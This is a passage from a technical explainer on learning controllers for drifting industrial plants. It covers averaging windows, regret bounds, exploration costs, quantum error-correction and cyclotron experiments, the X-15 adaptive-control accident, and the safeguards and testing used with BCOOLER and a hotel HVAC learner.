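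A fixed estimate that was perfect on the first day would be wrong by 0.15°F after 15 days and by 0.9°F after three months, so updating it soon becomes worthwhile. But if the thermometer only drifted up and down by 0.1°F, the fixed estimate would be better, because the noise in a 17-day average is larger than that.

### A jump inside the window

An averaging window that suits steady drift adjusts slowly to a jump. If a recalibration shifts the gap by 2°F, the average moves by only 0.12°F a day and takes 17 days to catch up. The squared errors over those days add up to about 21, as much as the steady drift produces in two and a half years.

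Restarting the average on the logged date of the recalibration avoids most of this. The squared error is then 0.25 on the first day, 0.25/2 on the second, 0.25/3 on the third, and so on, adding up to about 0.9 over the same 17 days. For a plant with occasional large jumps, knowing their dates therefore reduces the error far more than choosing the window well.

The formula also needs the drift rate $d$, which engineers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, avoid estimating it. Their method starts with the latest sample and keeps doubling the window until the longer and shorter windows give answers that differ by more than four times the statistical error. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, provided the samples are independent.

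That constant matters in practice, as the thermometer example shows if we take $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ as the statistical error. The 32-day and 64-day averages differ by about 0.16°F, which is within the limit of 0.35°F, so the method extends the window to 64 days. The 64-day and 128-day averages differ by 0.32°F, which is above the limit of 0.25°F, so it stops at 64 days. The error with that window is 0.33°F, about twice the best possible. (The full method adds further safety terms, which would lengthen the window.) The method does better with a large jump. Eight days after a shift of 2°F, the eight-day and 16-day averages differ by 1°F, and the method would keep only the eight days since the jump.

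For models that sort data into two classes, Mazzetto and Upfal also find that the best window and the error both grow with the cube root of a measure of the model's flexibility. A model eight times as flexible by this measure needs a window twice as long and has twice the error. The same reasoning suggests that a single estimated offset can follow faster changes than a neural network can.

### From one estimate to the total loss

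Let $B$ be the total change in a plant over $T$ steps, so that the drift per step is $B/T$. The typical error in the table grows with the cube root of the drift. If the loss at each step is proportional to that error, the total loss grows as

$T \times (B/T)^{1/3} = B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) proves that no method can guarantee slower growth in loss for a simple kind of problem. A program repeatedly picks one of several actions, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. The average rewards change over time, and an action has no lasting effect. The loss is how much less reward the program earns than it would by always picking the action that is currently best.

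The proof constructs a plant that is as hard to follow as possible. It divides time into batches of $m$ steps and, in each batch, makes one randomly chosen action better than the rest by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. That advantage is too small to detect reliably from $m$ noisy rewards, so the program loses about $\sqrt{m}$ in each batch, or $T/\sqrt{m}$ in total. Over $T/m$ batches, the total change is $B = T/m^{3/2}$. Eliminating $m$ again gives a loss of about $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Besbes and colleagues give an algorithm that nearly achieves this rate. If the rewards never change, the loss can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$.

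The average loss per step is $(B/T)^{1/3}$, where $B$ is the plant's total change over $T$ steps. This loss shrinks over time only if the plant changes less and less. If the plant fouls and gets cleaned at a steady pace, $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss levels off above zero. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) proves that no policy can avoid this in the problems it covers. To halve the average loss, the plant would have to change one-eighth as fast.

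A chiller is a harder case because today's action affects tomorrow's conditions. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) and *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extend the rate to reinforcement learning. *Learning to Control under Time-Varying Environment* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2022) and *Dynamic Regret Minimization for Control of Non-stationary Linear Dynamical Systems* (Luo, Gupta and Kolar, 2021) study machines whose response is linear but changes over time. For abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues proved a separate result about DARLING, their method for detecting changes with random episodes.

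| Result | Total loss grows as | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | A finite list of conditions and actions; an extra $T^{3/4}$ term if nobody knows the total change in advance |
| *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | A linear model with known inputs; known limits on how much changes in each stretch of time |
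| Han and colleagues | $T^{2/3}$ | A linear response; suitable restarts or a suitable window |
| Luo, Gupta and Kolar | $B^{2/5}T^{3/5}$ | A linear response; quadratic costs; a controller that keeps the machine stable is always available |
| Gerogiannis and colleagues | $\sqrt{NT}$ for $N$ jumps | A finite list of conditions, all of them reachable; enough time between jumps |

These rates leave out constant factors, so an engineer cannot use them to calculate how many days a chiller needs. They also cover the worst case, and a real plant changes more predictably. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a significant gap between theory and practice for an algorithm that has the $T^{2/3}$ rate and discards everything it has learned at scheduled times. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) shows that when the system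 varies a lot, a loss proportional to time is unavoidable for the main types of policy it considers.

### Paying for exploration

The window formula doesn't account for the extra power used to collect data. To learn which setting uses the least power, a controller has to try other settings that use more.

Take the earlier example in which a cooling-tower setpoint $x$ degrees away from the best one costs $x^2$ kW. The controller moves the setpoint up or down by $v$ degrees at random, which costs $v^2$ kW on average. If the power readings have independent noise of 10 kW, $n$ of them locate the best setpoint to within about $5/(v\sqrt{n})$ degrees, and the remaining error costs $25/(v^2n)$ kW. The total is

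$v^2 + 25/(v^2n)$

With a week of data, or about 2,000 readings, the best $v$ is 0.33°F and the total is 0.22 kW, half from exploring and half from the remaining error. Making the exploratory moves half as large or twice as large would roughly double the total.

If the best setpoint drifts by 0.05°F a day, the three- or four-day lag in the week's data adds 0.03 kW and brings the total to 0.25 kW. Adaptation then beats a fixed setpoint only if the best setpoint differs from the fixed one by more than 0.5°F on average. If the drift were 1°F a day, the controller would do best with less than a day of data, and its total would be about 0.8 kW. Adapting would then help only if the difference were more than 0.9°F.

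These losses are tiny for a 500 kW plant, but the example favors exploration because the noise is independent, the water responds before the next reading, and there is only one setpoint. Exploring 12 actions at once would cause larger losses.

If the controller chooses both the window and the size of its moves to suit the drift, its loss per step grows as the 2/5 power of the drift per step. Over $T$ steps with total drift $B$, the loss grows as $B^{2/5}T^{3/5}$, the rate that Luo, Gupta and Kolar proved for linear machines.

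A controller that always explores by the same amount wastes energy while the plant is stable. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of exploration to the drift. In its analysis, the loss per step is $C_1\xi/\lambda + C_2\lambda$, where $\xi$ is the drift in the best policy, $\lambda$ is the weight given to random behaviour, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is the loss from falling behind the drift, and the second is the loss from acting at random. The sum is smallest when $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\xi}$, so four times as much drift requires twice the weight on exploration.

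Nobody can measure $\xi$ directly, so Wang and colleagues use errors in the controller's value estimates as a stand-in. In 12 simulated tasks, this method reduced the harm from drift and shortened recovery from sudden changes. On a plant, a faulty sensor could probably cause the same errors, and the controller would explore more when it should alert a technician.

### Steering a quantum processor

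Google has tested continuous adaptation on far faster hardware. A quantum processor stores information in fragile components called qubits and controls them with microwave pulses and magnetic fields. The best pulse settings drift with temperature and material defects, so operators normally stop the computation to recalibrate. Error correction spreads one piece of information over many qubits and checks them about a million times a second.

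Sivak, Morvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, used the error checks as a learning signal instead. Their controller managed more than a thousand settings in most of the experiments and 924 in the drift test. For each one, it kept a best guess and a spread around that guess. A typical learning round had four steps:

1. The controller drew 40 candidate sets of values from around its best guesses.
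2. The processor ran 100,000 error-correction cycles with each candidate.
3. The program counted the errors that each candidate produced.
4. The controller moved its best guesses a little towards the candidates with fewer errors.

The algorithm kept the spreads from shrinking to zero, so exploration never stopped. Because each error check involves only nearby qubits, the program could also trace an error to a limited group of settings.

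The researchers then added artificial drift to several settings at once, including sudden steps and smooth waves. After a step in the strength of one pulse, the controller's response time was about 130 rounds. If the response is exponential, the controller removes 63% of the error in that time and 90% in about 300 rounds. Larger changes took longer to correct. When the researchers scrambled all the settings until the stored information was lost, recovery took about 1,000 rounds.

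Compared with a fixed policy, adaptation lowered the rate of *logical errors*, those that survive correction, by 24% on average and made that rate 2.4 times as stable, measured by its standard deviation. Adapting the decoder as well (the program that works out which correction to apply) raised these figures to 31% and 3.5 times. However, the researchers retrained the decoder afterwards on saved data rather than adapting it live.

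None of these figures includes the performance lost during exploration. Sivak and colleagues measured performance with only the best guesses, not with the 40 candidates, most of which were worse. This was fair in their experiment because they prepared the stored information afresh for every trial. In a long computation, each bad candidate would add errors to the result.

They therefore simulated a smaller processor with 41 settings, all drifting in the same smooth wave, and counted every error that the candidates caused. With these errors included, adaptation beat the fixed policy only when the drift was slower than about one cycle per 150 rounds. The best guesses alone beat the fixed policy over a much wider range of speeds, so much of the limit came from the errors caused by exploring. At one cycle per 1,000 rounds, a moderate amount of exploration came close to the best possible performance.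 With ten times that weight on exploration, the noise spoiled the result, and with a tenth of that weight, the controller could not keep up with the drift.

This threshold applies to drift that moves back and forth around a midpoint. The fixed policy in the simulation was set to the midpoint of the wave, so its error never exceeded the wave's amplitude. Fouling and wear push the plant in one direction for months, so a fixed policy gets steadily worse, and adaptation should be worthwhile even at drift speeds where it would not have helped in the simulation.

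In *Real-time noise adaptive quantum error correction by multi-agent learning*, Guatto, Preti and colleagues (2026) show in simulation why small misalignments take so long to find. The error rate barely changes near the best setting, so detecting a misalignment half as large takes 16 times as many measurements. At each step, their controller makes an update only if the expected gain is large enough to justify it.

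The power curve of a chiller has the same flat bottom. In the cooling-tower example, a setpoint 1°F off wastes 1 kW, and averaging 10 kW of noise down to that size takes 100 readings, or about eight hours. A setpoint 0.5°F off wastes only 0.25 kW, so the averaging takes 1,600 readings, or nearly six days. Deliberately moving the setpoint to either side reveals the error sooner, because it measures the slope of the curve.

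### A night on the cyclotron

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland runs a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates protons along a widening spiral, as the first stage of a larger accelerator. Protons that stray from the path and hit the equipment are called *beam losses*. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2 Cyclotron*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) let a learned policy adjust 13 currents and one voltage during a 12-day campaign. They trained the policy separately for five configurations of the machine, and each training run took about one to six hours.

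On three nights, the policy ran alone with its weights frozen and without exploration. It still responded to its readings and corrected small disturbances that the researchers added. In one configuration, in which the protons made 74 turns, beam losses rose gradually overnight, but never enough to trigger a safety shut-off. About 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought the losses back to nearly zero, whereas the original training for that configuration had taken 5.8 hours and triggered 51 safety responses.

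In the other two configurations, losses stayed low all night without retraining. But the researchers had set a stricter target for those nights, which made the policy keep correcting until the beam was closer to ideal. Haj Tahar and colleagues did not test whether the stricter target would also have prevented the rise in losses in the 74-turn configuration, so the brief retraining worked there but may not have been necessary.

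The magnets' slow response limited how fast the controller could learn. After a change in the main current, the beam took about 60 seconds to settle. The researchers cut this to 10 seconds by briefly changing the current by twice the intended amount and then bringing it back. Without that step, the half hour of retraining would have taken up to three hours. A chiller controller can't use this method as freely, because overshooting a setpoint could push the water past a temperature limit.

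### What carries over to a slower plant

Whether adaptation can keep up depends on how long the plant takes to change compared with how long its controller takes to learn. A learning round on Google's processor takes one to ten minutes with the present equipment, so a response time of 130 rounds is 2 to 22 hours. Sivak and colleagues estimate that a round would take about four seconds in a live computation, which would cut the response time to under nine minutes.

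If a chiller plant used the same method and judged each candidate on 15 minutes of power data, a round of 40 candidates would take 10 hours. The response time would then be 54 days, and the threshold of one cycle per 150 rounds would be one cycle every 62 days. A heat exchanger that needs cleaning every 64 days, like the one in the antifouling study, would be very close to that threshold. A yearly cycle would be about six times slower than the threshold, so adaptation could still help.

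This conversion probably overestimates how quickly the chiller's controller could adapt. Fifteen minutes of noisy power readings give less information than 100,000 error-correction cycles, and the weather changes between one candidate and the next. The processor's controller could also learn many settings in parallel because each error check depended on only some of them. In simulations with up to about 39,000 settings, it learned as fast on a larger processor as on a smaller one, although the speed depended on how many settings controlled each operation. A chiller plant's total power depends on all its machines, so separate meters on the compressors, pumps and fans would recover only part of that advantage.

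When equipment drifts slowly, there is more time to collect data for adaptation. In the thermometer example, a 17-day window works because the thermometer drifts by only 0.17°F in that time. Fouling is harder to adapt to with a network that needs three weeks of data, because most of the damage can occur in the first two months.

Jumps set a separate limit. If a controller needs $R$ days to recover from each jump and jumps arrive every $J$ days, it spends $R/J$ of its time recovering. With a cleaning, a recalibration and two software updates in a year, a three-week recovery takes up 23% of the time. With four software updates in three months, jumps arrive about every 23 days, and the same controller would rarely be up to date. Grouping those updates into one release would help more than a faster learning algorithm that cut the recovery to two weeks.

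## What can go wrong when a controller learns on a running plant?

A controller that learns on a running plant acts on each new estimate before anyone knows whether it is right. If the estimate is wrong, the plant runs badly, and the controller then learns from the resulting data. The best-documented failure of this kind helped destroy an aircraft. Some of these failures do harm within seconds, and others take most of a year to appear.

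### Trying an action that breaks a limit

A controller explores by trying actions whose effects are uncertain, so the predictions that should keep the plant within its limits are least reliable while it explores. In the cyclotron experiments, training a policy for one configuration set off 51 safety responses in under six hours, which few plant owners would accept. *Efficient learning-based predictive control for acid gas abatement in waste to energy* (Wu, Cordoba-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) studies a waste incinerator in Italy, where too little reagent in the flue gas can let out illegal amounts of hydrogen chloride. It describes experiments with the feedback control disconnected as "impractical and potentially dangerous".

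BCOOLER had 59 limits on its actions, such as a maximum setpoint, and could guarantee that it met them by checking each action before sending it. Its 24 limits on readings depended on how the plant responded, so checking an action beforehand could not guarantee that they would be met. To leave a margin for error, BCOOLER rejected an action if the predicted reading plus one standard deviation of its ten networks' predictions went over the limit. With a limit of 45°F, a predicted peak of 44.4°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.5°F and fails if it is 0.8°F.

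Even if that standard deviation measured the true uncertainty, an action at the boundary would break the limit about one time in six. Requiring two standard deviations would cut this to about one in 44 but also rule out more of the actions from which the controller could learn most. As in the earlier cleaning example, pessimism offers no protection when all ten networks give the same outdated answer.

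Hard limits sacrifice less learning but take a lot of human effort, because someone has to write them correctly. The building managers had never had to express their limits as formulas. Luo and colleagues found that the limits sometimes conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. At other times the limits ruled out actions that BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen and that Trane's program took. The engineers had to work through such cases with Trane and relax the limits.

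### Learning from a bad reading

A bad reading can do more lasting harm to a learning controller than to a fixed one, because the learning controller also trains on it and can keep making mistakes after the fault ends. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for hotels in which a small network predicts the next temperature at every air-conditioning unit and adjusts its weights every five minutes. To protect the weights from bad data, the software fills in missing values from the unit's usual pattern at that time of day, cuts off physically implausible values, removes numerical errors such as infinities, limits the size of each update, and rejects faulty cycles before saving the weights.

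The limit on updates prevents one bad reading from moving any weight by more than the learning rate, however large the error. When Ali and colleagues replayed a hotel's records, the forecasts settled within 5 to 45 minutes after three brief spikes of 3.3 to 5.1°C.

A lasting sensor fault can do more damage than a single bad reading because its errors accumulate. With a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, one bad reading can move a weight by 0.0001, but a day of 288 bad readings can move it by 0.029. A thermometer that reads 2°F high stays well within the plausible range, passes all five checks and moves the weights in the same direction every time. Lowering the learning rate would slow the damage, but it would slow the response to a real change in the plant by the same factor. The controller can distinguish a fault from a real change only by comparing the thermometer with other sensors.

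### Compensation that hides wear

Feedback hides fouling by raising compressor output, until the compressor reaches full output. On an ordinary day, the chiller loop in the earlier example can lose 40% of its cooling power before that happens, falling from 0.20 to 0.12°F for each per cent of compressor output, but on a hot day it can lose only 10%.

With a conventional controller, an operator could at least notice that the compressor was drawing more power than expected. A learning controller can hide that sign too, by updating its estimate of the plant's power draw to match the actual draw and possibly by shifting load to the other machines.

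The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, is a clear example of such masking. One of the three aircraft had a flight control system that adjusted itself to changing conditions. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that engineers coated one of that aircraft's two horizontal tail surfaces with about half an inch of experimental material without changing its handling. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because of duplicate electronics and partly because the system compensated.

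NASA considered this an advantage, and in flights of about 12 minutes it probably was. But the pilots were uncomfortable about losing familiar cues, such as the change in trim that confirms the landing gear has come down. On a plant that runs for years, operators who lose such cues can miss a needed repair.

The safeguard is an alarm on the compensation, which could compare the chiller's estimated cooling power with its value after the last cleaning. To give warning before the hot day in the example, the alarm would have to go off when the chiller had lost less than 10% of its cooling power, which would make false alarms more common. Staff would also have to investigate a machine that was still delivering water at the right temperature.

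### Estimates that wander when nothing happens

The X-15's adaptive system also had trouble when there was too little movement to learn from. It adjusted three numbers, the *gains* for pitch, roll and yaw, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded to an error in the aircraft's rotation. The system had no neural network and no stored data. The gains need to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, and much lower in dense air. The system set them without measuring air density, by raising each gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the aircraft was close to instability, and then holding the gain near that value.

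This method stops raising the gains only when it detects oscillation. In quiet flight, slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements, so the system detected no oscillation and the gains drifted above the critical value. When a larger movement took up the slack, the controls shook until the gains came down. NASA largely stopped the shaking by making the gains fall faster and by slowing the system's servos, which had moved too fast for the control-surface actuators to follow.

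A learning controller on a chiller can fail in a similar way. Suppose it estimates that each per cent of compressor output cools the water by $\hat{K}$ degrees, and corrects an error $e$ by changing the output by $e/\hat{K}$. If the true value is $K$, the next error is

$e(1 - K/\hat{K})$

With the correct estimate of $K$, 0.20, the controller removes the error in one step. On a quiet night the output hardly changes, so the readings contain almost no information about $K$, and noise might push the estimate down to 0.08. In the morning a change in load puts the water 0.5°F off target. Each correction is now 2.5 times as large as it should be, and the error goes from 0.5 to −0.75, 1.1, −1.7 and 2.5°F in four steps. These large swings provide plenty of information about $K$, so the estimate soon recovers and the loop settles, but the same thing can happen after another quiet night.

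Bounding the estimate prevents the burst. If the controller never lets $\hat{K}$ fall below 0.12, each error is at most two-thirds the size of the last. But if heavy fouling later lowers the true value below 0.12, the controller will correct errors more slowly than it could without the bound. The other safeguard is a minimum of excitation, which means making small deliberate changes in output to keep the estimate accurate all night. These changes use some energy, and near a temperature limit they also force the controller to aim further from the limit. If the water temperature has to vary by 0.3°F, the controller must aim for 44.7°F instead of 45°F.

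### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the X-15 with the adaptive system broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The times in the table come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a set of NASA slides by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

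| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
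| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system begins to oscillate and drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical disturbance started the accident, not the adaptive system, and it came from a motor that had never been tested for high altitude. Barshi and colleagues also blame a cockpit instrument with two easily confused modes, and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good even after signs of trouble had appeared. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted it.

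The adaptive system contributed most in the last 17 seconds. After Adams had recovered from the spin, the oscillation put loads on the structure, and Barshi and colleagues believe these loads destroyed it. They think that switching the system off would probably have prevented the oscillation. Adams was supposed to do this when he took direct control of the rockets, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. They think the system also contributed earlier, to a lesser extent, because its design let an internal failure interfere with the pilot's control. NASA's 1971 report describes the end slightly differently. In that account, the system could no longer damp the aircraft's motions after the spin, so they continued until the forces exceeded the structural limits.

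The likely mechanism is the one that caused the shaking, on a larger scale. The gains rise to their maximum in thin air, and the air thickened quickly during the dive. The actuators could not move as fast as the system commanded, so the surfaces lagged and their late corrections reinforced the oscillation. In earlier problems of this kind, large signals had overloaded the electronics and hidden the oscillation that should have made the gains fall.

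A different reconstruction, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, puts the system's failure earlier. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The gains could not compensate, and the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. A modern adaptive controller they designed recovered from the same fault. But they assumed the 80% figure, had no flight recordings, and did not reproduce the recovery from the spin in their simulation. NASA's sequence of events is better supported because Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) worked from reconstructed flight data in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*.

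NASA (2015) points out that engineers had known about the oscillation for years and considered it harmless on its own. It became deadly when combined with other faults.

### Handing control back

The chiller plants had an automatic fallback, while the X-15's depended on a busy pilot remembering to use it. Trane's rule-based program ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. The system returned control to Trane's program if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. The engineers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. An operator had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

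Requiring a manual restart prevents a faulty controller from switching itself on and off all night, and it makes someone look for the cause. Luo and colleagues discovered some of their data problems only because BCOOLER had lost control of the plant. A day under the fallback wastes little energy, about 1,200 kWh for a 500 kW plant on which the learned controller saves 10%. The owner also has to keep the old program in working order, and each handover disturbs the plant, so Luo and colleagues left the two hours after each one out of their comparison.

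A fallback can also stop the controller from learning about the change that caused it to lose control. Luo and colleagues do not report such a case, but suppose a technician repairs the chiller thermometer that BCOOLER had learned to offset by 2°F. BCOOLER overshoots the limit, and within the hour Trane's program takes over. It runs the plant for a week, producing plenty of records with the repaired thermometer. But at one stage BCOOLER's team trained it only on data from its own operation. With that training, BCOOLER would return with nearly the same networks and make the same mistake. The remedy is to include the fallback's records from after the change, even though they contain less excitation.

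### Forgetting summer during winter

A network uses the same weights in every season, so training it on winter data also changes the weights that hold what it learned in summer.

A model updated only on winter data can make poor predictions in summer. Suppose a model predicts power as a single weight $w$ times the cooling load, and the plant uses 0.5 kW per ton in winter and 0.7 in summer, when the condenser water is warmer. After months of winter updates, $w$ is 0.5. On the first hot day, the model predicts 400 kW for a load of 800 tons, but the plant draws 560 kW. A larger network that also receives the outdoor temperature can represent both seasons, but winter training can still disturb the weights that its summer predictions depend on, and there are no summer records in the winter data to correct them.

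Storing records from every season and mixing some into each update guards against forgetting. It also slows adaptation, because last summer's records may describe a dirtier plant, as in the earlier example of a September cleaning.

Some predictions hardly need the protection of old records. The temperature network in the hotel system keeps none, apart from a running average of roughly the last three days. Over 18 months of replayed data, covering every change of season, its average error was 0.38°C for the large air-handling units, without any separate retraining. It could relearn quickly enough because it predicts only five minutes ahead and receives a new measurement to learn from every five minutes. Predicting that far ahead is also easy, and Ali and colleagues do not compare the network with a forecast that repeats the last reading. A chiller policy that needs weeks to learn hot-weather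 settings could not adapt that quickly in June.

### Networks that stop learning

After long training on changing data, a network may also lose some of its ability to learn. This can happen, for example, in networks with units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so much that this sum is negative for every record, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the prediction, so training stops adjusting them and the unit keeps outputting zero. As more units reach this state, less of the network can respond to new data.

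Ali and colleagues ran into a faster version of this problem. Their controller includes a *critic*, a network that estimates action values, and an early design limited those estimates to a fixed range. Once an estimate reached either limit, adjusting the weights no longer changed it, and training stalled. This happened in a replay of 60 days of operation, and the policy drifted until its valve positions differed from the existing controller's by 49 to 90 percentage points. They removed the limits from the estimates. This was a design fault that appeared within 60 days of data, so we can learn little from it about gradual decline over years, which BCOOLER's three-month experiments were also too short to reveal.

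Training a fresh network from stored records restores the ability to learn, but it takes computing time and another round of testing. The restart also has to be deliberate. Ali and colleagues warn that a network accidentally restarted from random weights will output noise while appearing to work normally, so their software does not start if the saved weights do not fit the network.

### Learning each night in a hotel

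The hotel system combines most of these safeguards. A small computer in each building, with 15 GB of memory, runs the temperature forecaster, a learned policy for the chilled-water valves, and a statistical model that estimates how much energy the building would have used without the policy. Every five minutes the policy sets each unit's valve between 0 and 100% open. Its reward penalises discomfort, energy use above a target and abrupt valve movements. The reward includes no bonus for using less energy than the target, because the policy could get one by closing the valve and letting the room get hot.

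Several fixed rules, none of them learned, limit what the policy can do:

- A valve can move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle from the last position commanded by any controller.
- The software holds each position for three cycles and ignores changes of less than 2 points.
- A unit can move from trial to active control after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40%, or on an operator's decision.
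- The software returns a unit to trial mode if the measured violation rate reaches 60%.
- The building's control system receives commands only for units that its register lists as live.

Under the first rule, a closed valve takes at least 50 minutes to open fully, which protects the plant from an erratic command but slows the cooling of a hot room. The 60% threshold is surprisingly loose for an automatic safeguard.

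The computer trains a new policy at two in the morning, making up to 10,000 updates in about 45 minutes from a mixture of the day's records and older ones. A penalty keeps the new policy's actions close to those of the deployed policy. A separate program then scores the new policy on data from Sundays left out of training. The next section discusses how such scores should decide approval. The software deploys a new version by replacing the policy file in a single operation between two decisions, and engineers can restore the old version by copying its file back.

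This design replaced a first generation that trained in a simulator built from the building's logs. In those logs, open valves coincided with hot rooms because the old controller opened valves when rooms were hot. On some units the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect, and on 26 of 45 units the simulated energy use fell as the valve opened. Ali and colleagues now train directly on the recorded transitions, which removes the simulator's errors. This doesn't add excitation, because the records still come from the existing controller until the policy controls real valves.

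The policy has not yet controlled any real units. Since 19 September 2026, a frozen first-generation version has run in trial mode on 104 units in one hotel, where the software logs its recommendations but does not carry them out. Each round of decisions for 95 units takes less than 0.2 seconds. The recommended openings rise with room temperature, as they should (correlation 0.55). The recommendations tend to jump between extremes for one class of unit that was missing from the policy's training. A faulty meter has left energy use unmeasured. The nightly learner has also run only in trial mode, and Ali and colleagues have published no interim results for it. They state that they have not established any effect on comfort or energy.

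### Continuous learning or scheduled retraining

Ali and colleagues object to the usual practice of training a policy elsewhere, freezing it and retraining it periodically. A frozen policy cannot adapt, and their own first-generation system needed a separate training campaign for each site. The best argument for continuous learning is that equipment does not change on a timetable. If engineers retrain every 90 days, an average of 45 days will pass between a recalibration on a random date and the next retraining. A policy that learns nightly starts adapting the same night, although it may still need weeks of data.

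The best argument for freezing a controller is that people can then know what they have tested. Ali and colleagues estimate that it would take about four weeks to measure a 10% energy saving even roughly, and four months for a 5% saving. A policy that changes every night would go through about 28 versions in four weeks, so the result would not measure the performance of any single version.

Supporters of continuous learning can argue that engineers should test the learning procedure and its limits instead of each version, but this works only if the limits restrict the total change over time. If each night's version may differ from the previous one by 5 percentage points of valve opening, the policy could be 50 points from the tested version after ten nights. The live form of the hotel system avoids this by tying every new version to the same original policy, with a target median difference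 of 5 points or less. This makes the system safer but leaves it little room to adapt, so it behaves much like a frozen controller with small corrections.

There is little evidence that continuous learning performs better. In Wu and colleagues' simulation of the incinerator, a controller that updated its model every six hours kept emissions a third closer to their target than a conventional controller did. Updating every three hours risked fitting noise, and updating every 24 hours gave poor predictions early on. But the simulated plant never changed, so the updates were only improving an imperfect first model. A single good retraining might have worked as well.

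The X-15 offers a rare comparison on real equipment, because one aircraft had an adaptive control system and the other two had fixed-gain systems. Pilots rated the adaptive system higher in thin air, where it damped the aircraft's motions sooner, and rated the systems about the same elsewhere. Adaptation therefore carried risks throughout the flight but clearly helped in only part of it.

NASA compromised on the Space Launch System, a large rocket, by adding a simple adaptive part to a fixed controller that still provides most of the control. The adaptive part makes the controller respond more strongly when the tracking error is excessive and less strongly when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA tested this design in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated launch trajectories.

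A similar division would suit a chiller plant. The controller could continuously update a few bounded quantities, such as a thermometer offset and the chiller's efficiency, while its policy stayed frozen. Engineers would retrain the policy on a schedule and after any logged cleaning, recalibration or software update, once enough new data had come in. This would remove most of the 45-day wait for recorded changes, but not for unrecorded ones.

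## How is an updated controller tested and approved?

Each retraining produces a controller that has never run the plant. Before relying on it, engineers need evidence that it stays within operating limits and uses no more energy than the version it replaces. Running both versions to compare their electricity use is difficult because the equipment, the weather and the building's load all change during the test.

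### Alternate days

Suppose fouling raises a plant's power use by 0.1% a day during a 90-day test. If the old controller runs for the first 45 days and the new one for the last 45, fouling alone makes the plant use an average of 4.5% more power during the new controller's half. A true saving of 9% then looks like about 5%. If the controllers alternate daily, their average running dates are only a day apart and the error shrinks to 0.1%.

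Luo and colleagues therefore switched daily between BCOOLER and Trane's program. A week has an odd number of days, so each controller ran on each day of the week once every two weeks, which matters because a building's load follows a weekly cycle. They discarded the two hours after each switch, when the plant could still be responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups in which the plant had spent more time.

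Some invented figures show why the bins matter.

| | Cool hours, low load | Hot hours, high load | Average over all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 200 kW for 100 hours | 500 kW for 100 hours | 350 kW |
| New controller | 180 kW for 150 hours | 475 kW for 50 hours | 254 kW |

The new controller saved 10% in the cooler bin and 5% in the hotter one, which averages 8.1% when weighted by time. The saving in total kilowatt-hours is lower, at 7.0%, because the hot hours use more electricity and the new controller saves a smaller share of it. Comparing the overall averages gives a saving of more than a quarter, but only because the new controller happened to run in cooler weather.

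BCOOLER's savings had the same pattern. They were larger in cool weather and at low load, possibly because a controller has little room for trade-offs when machines run near full capacity. Each trial lasted three months in a season of changing weather (one ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021), so a plant with a long, hot summer would probably save less over a full year.

Alternating the controllers day by day cannot reveal slow damage, because both run the same machines. If BCOOLER had let scale build up by slowing the condenser water, Trane's program would have run the same dirty chillers the next day, and the comparison would have shown no difference.

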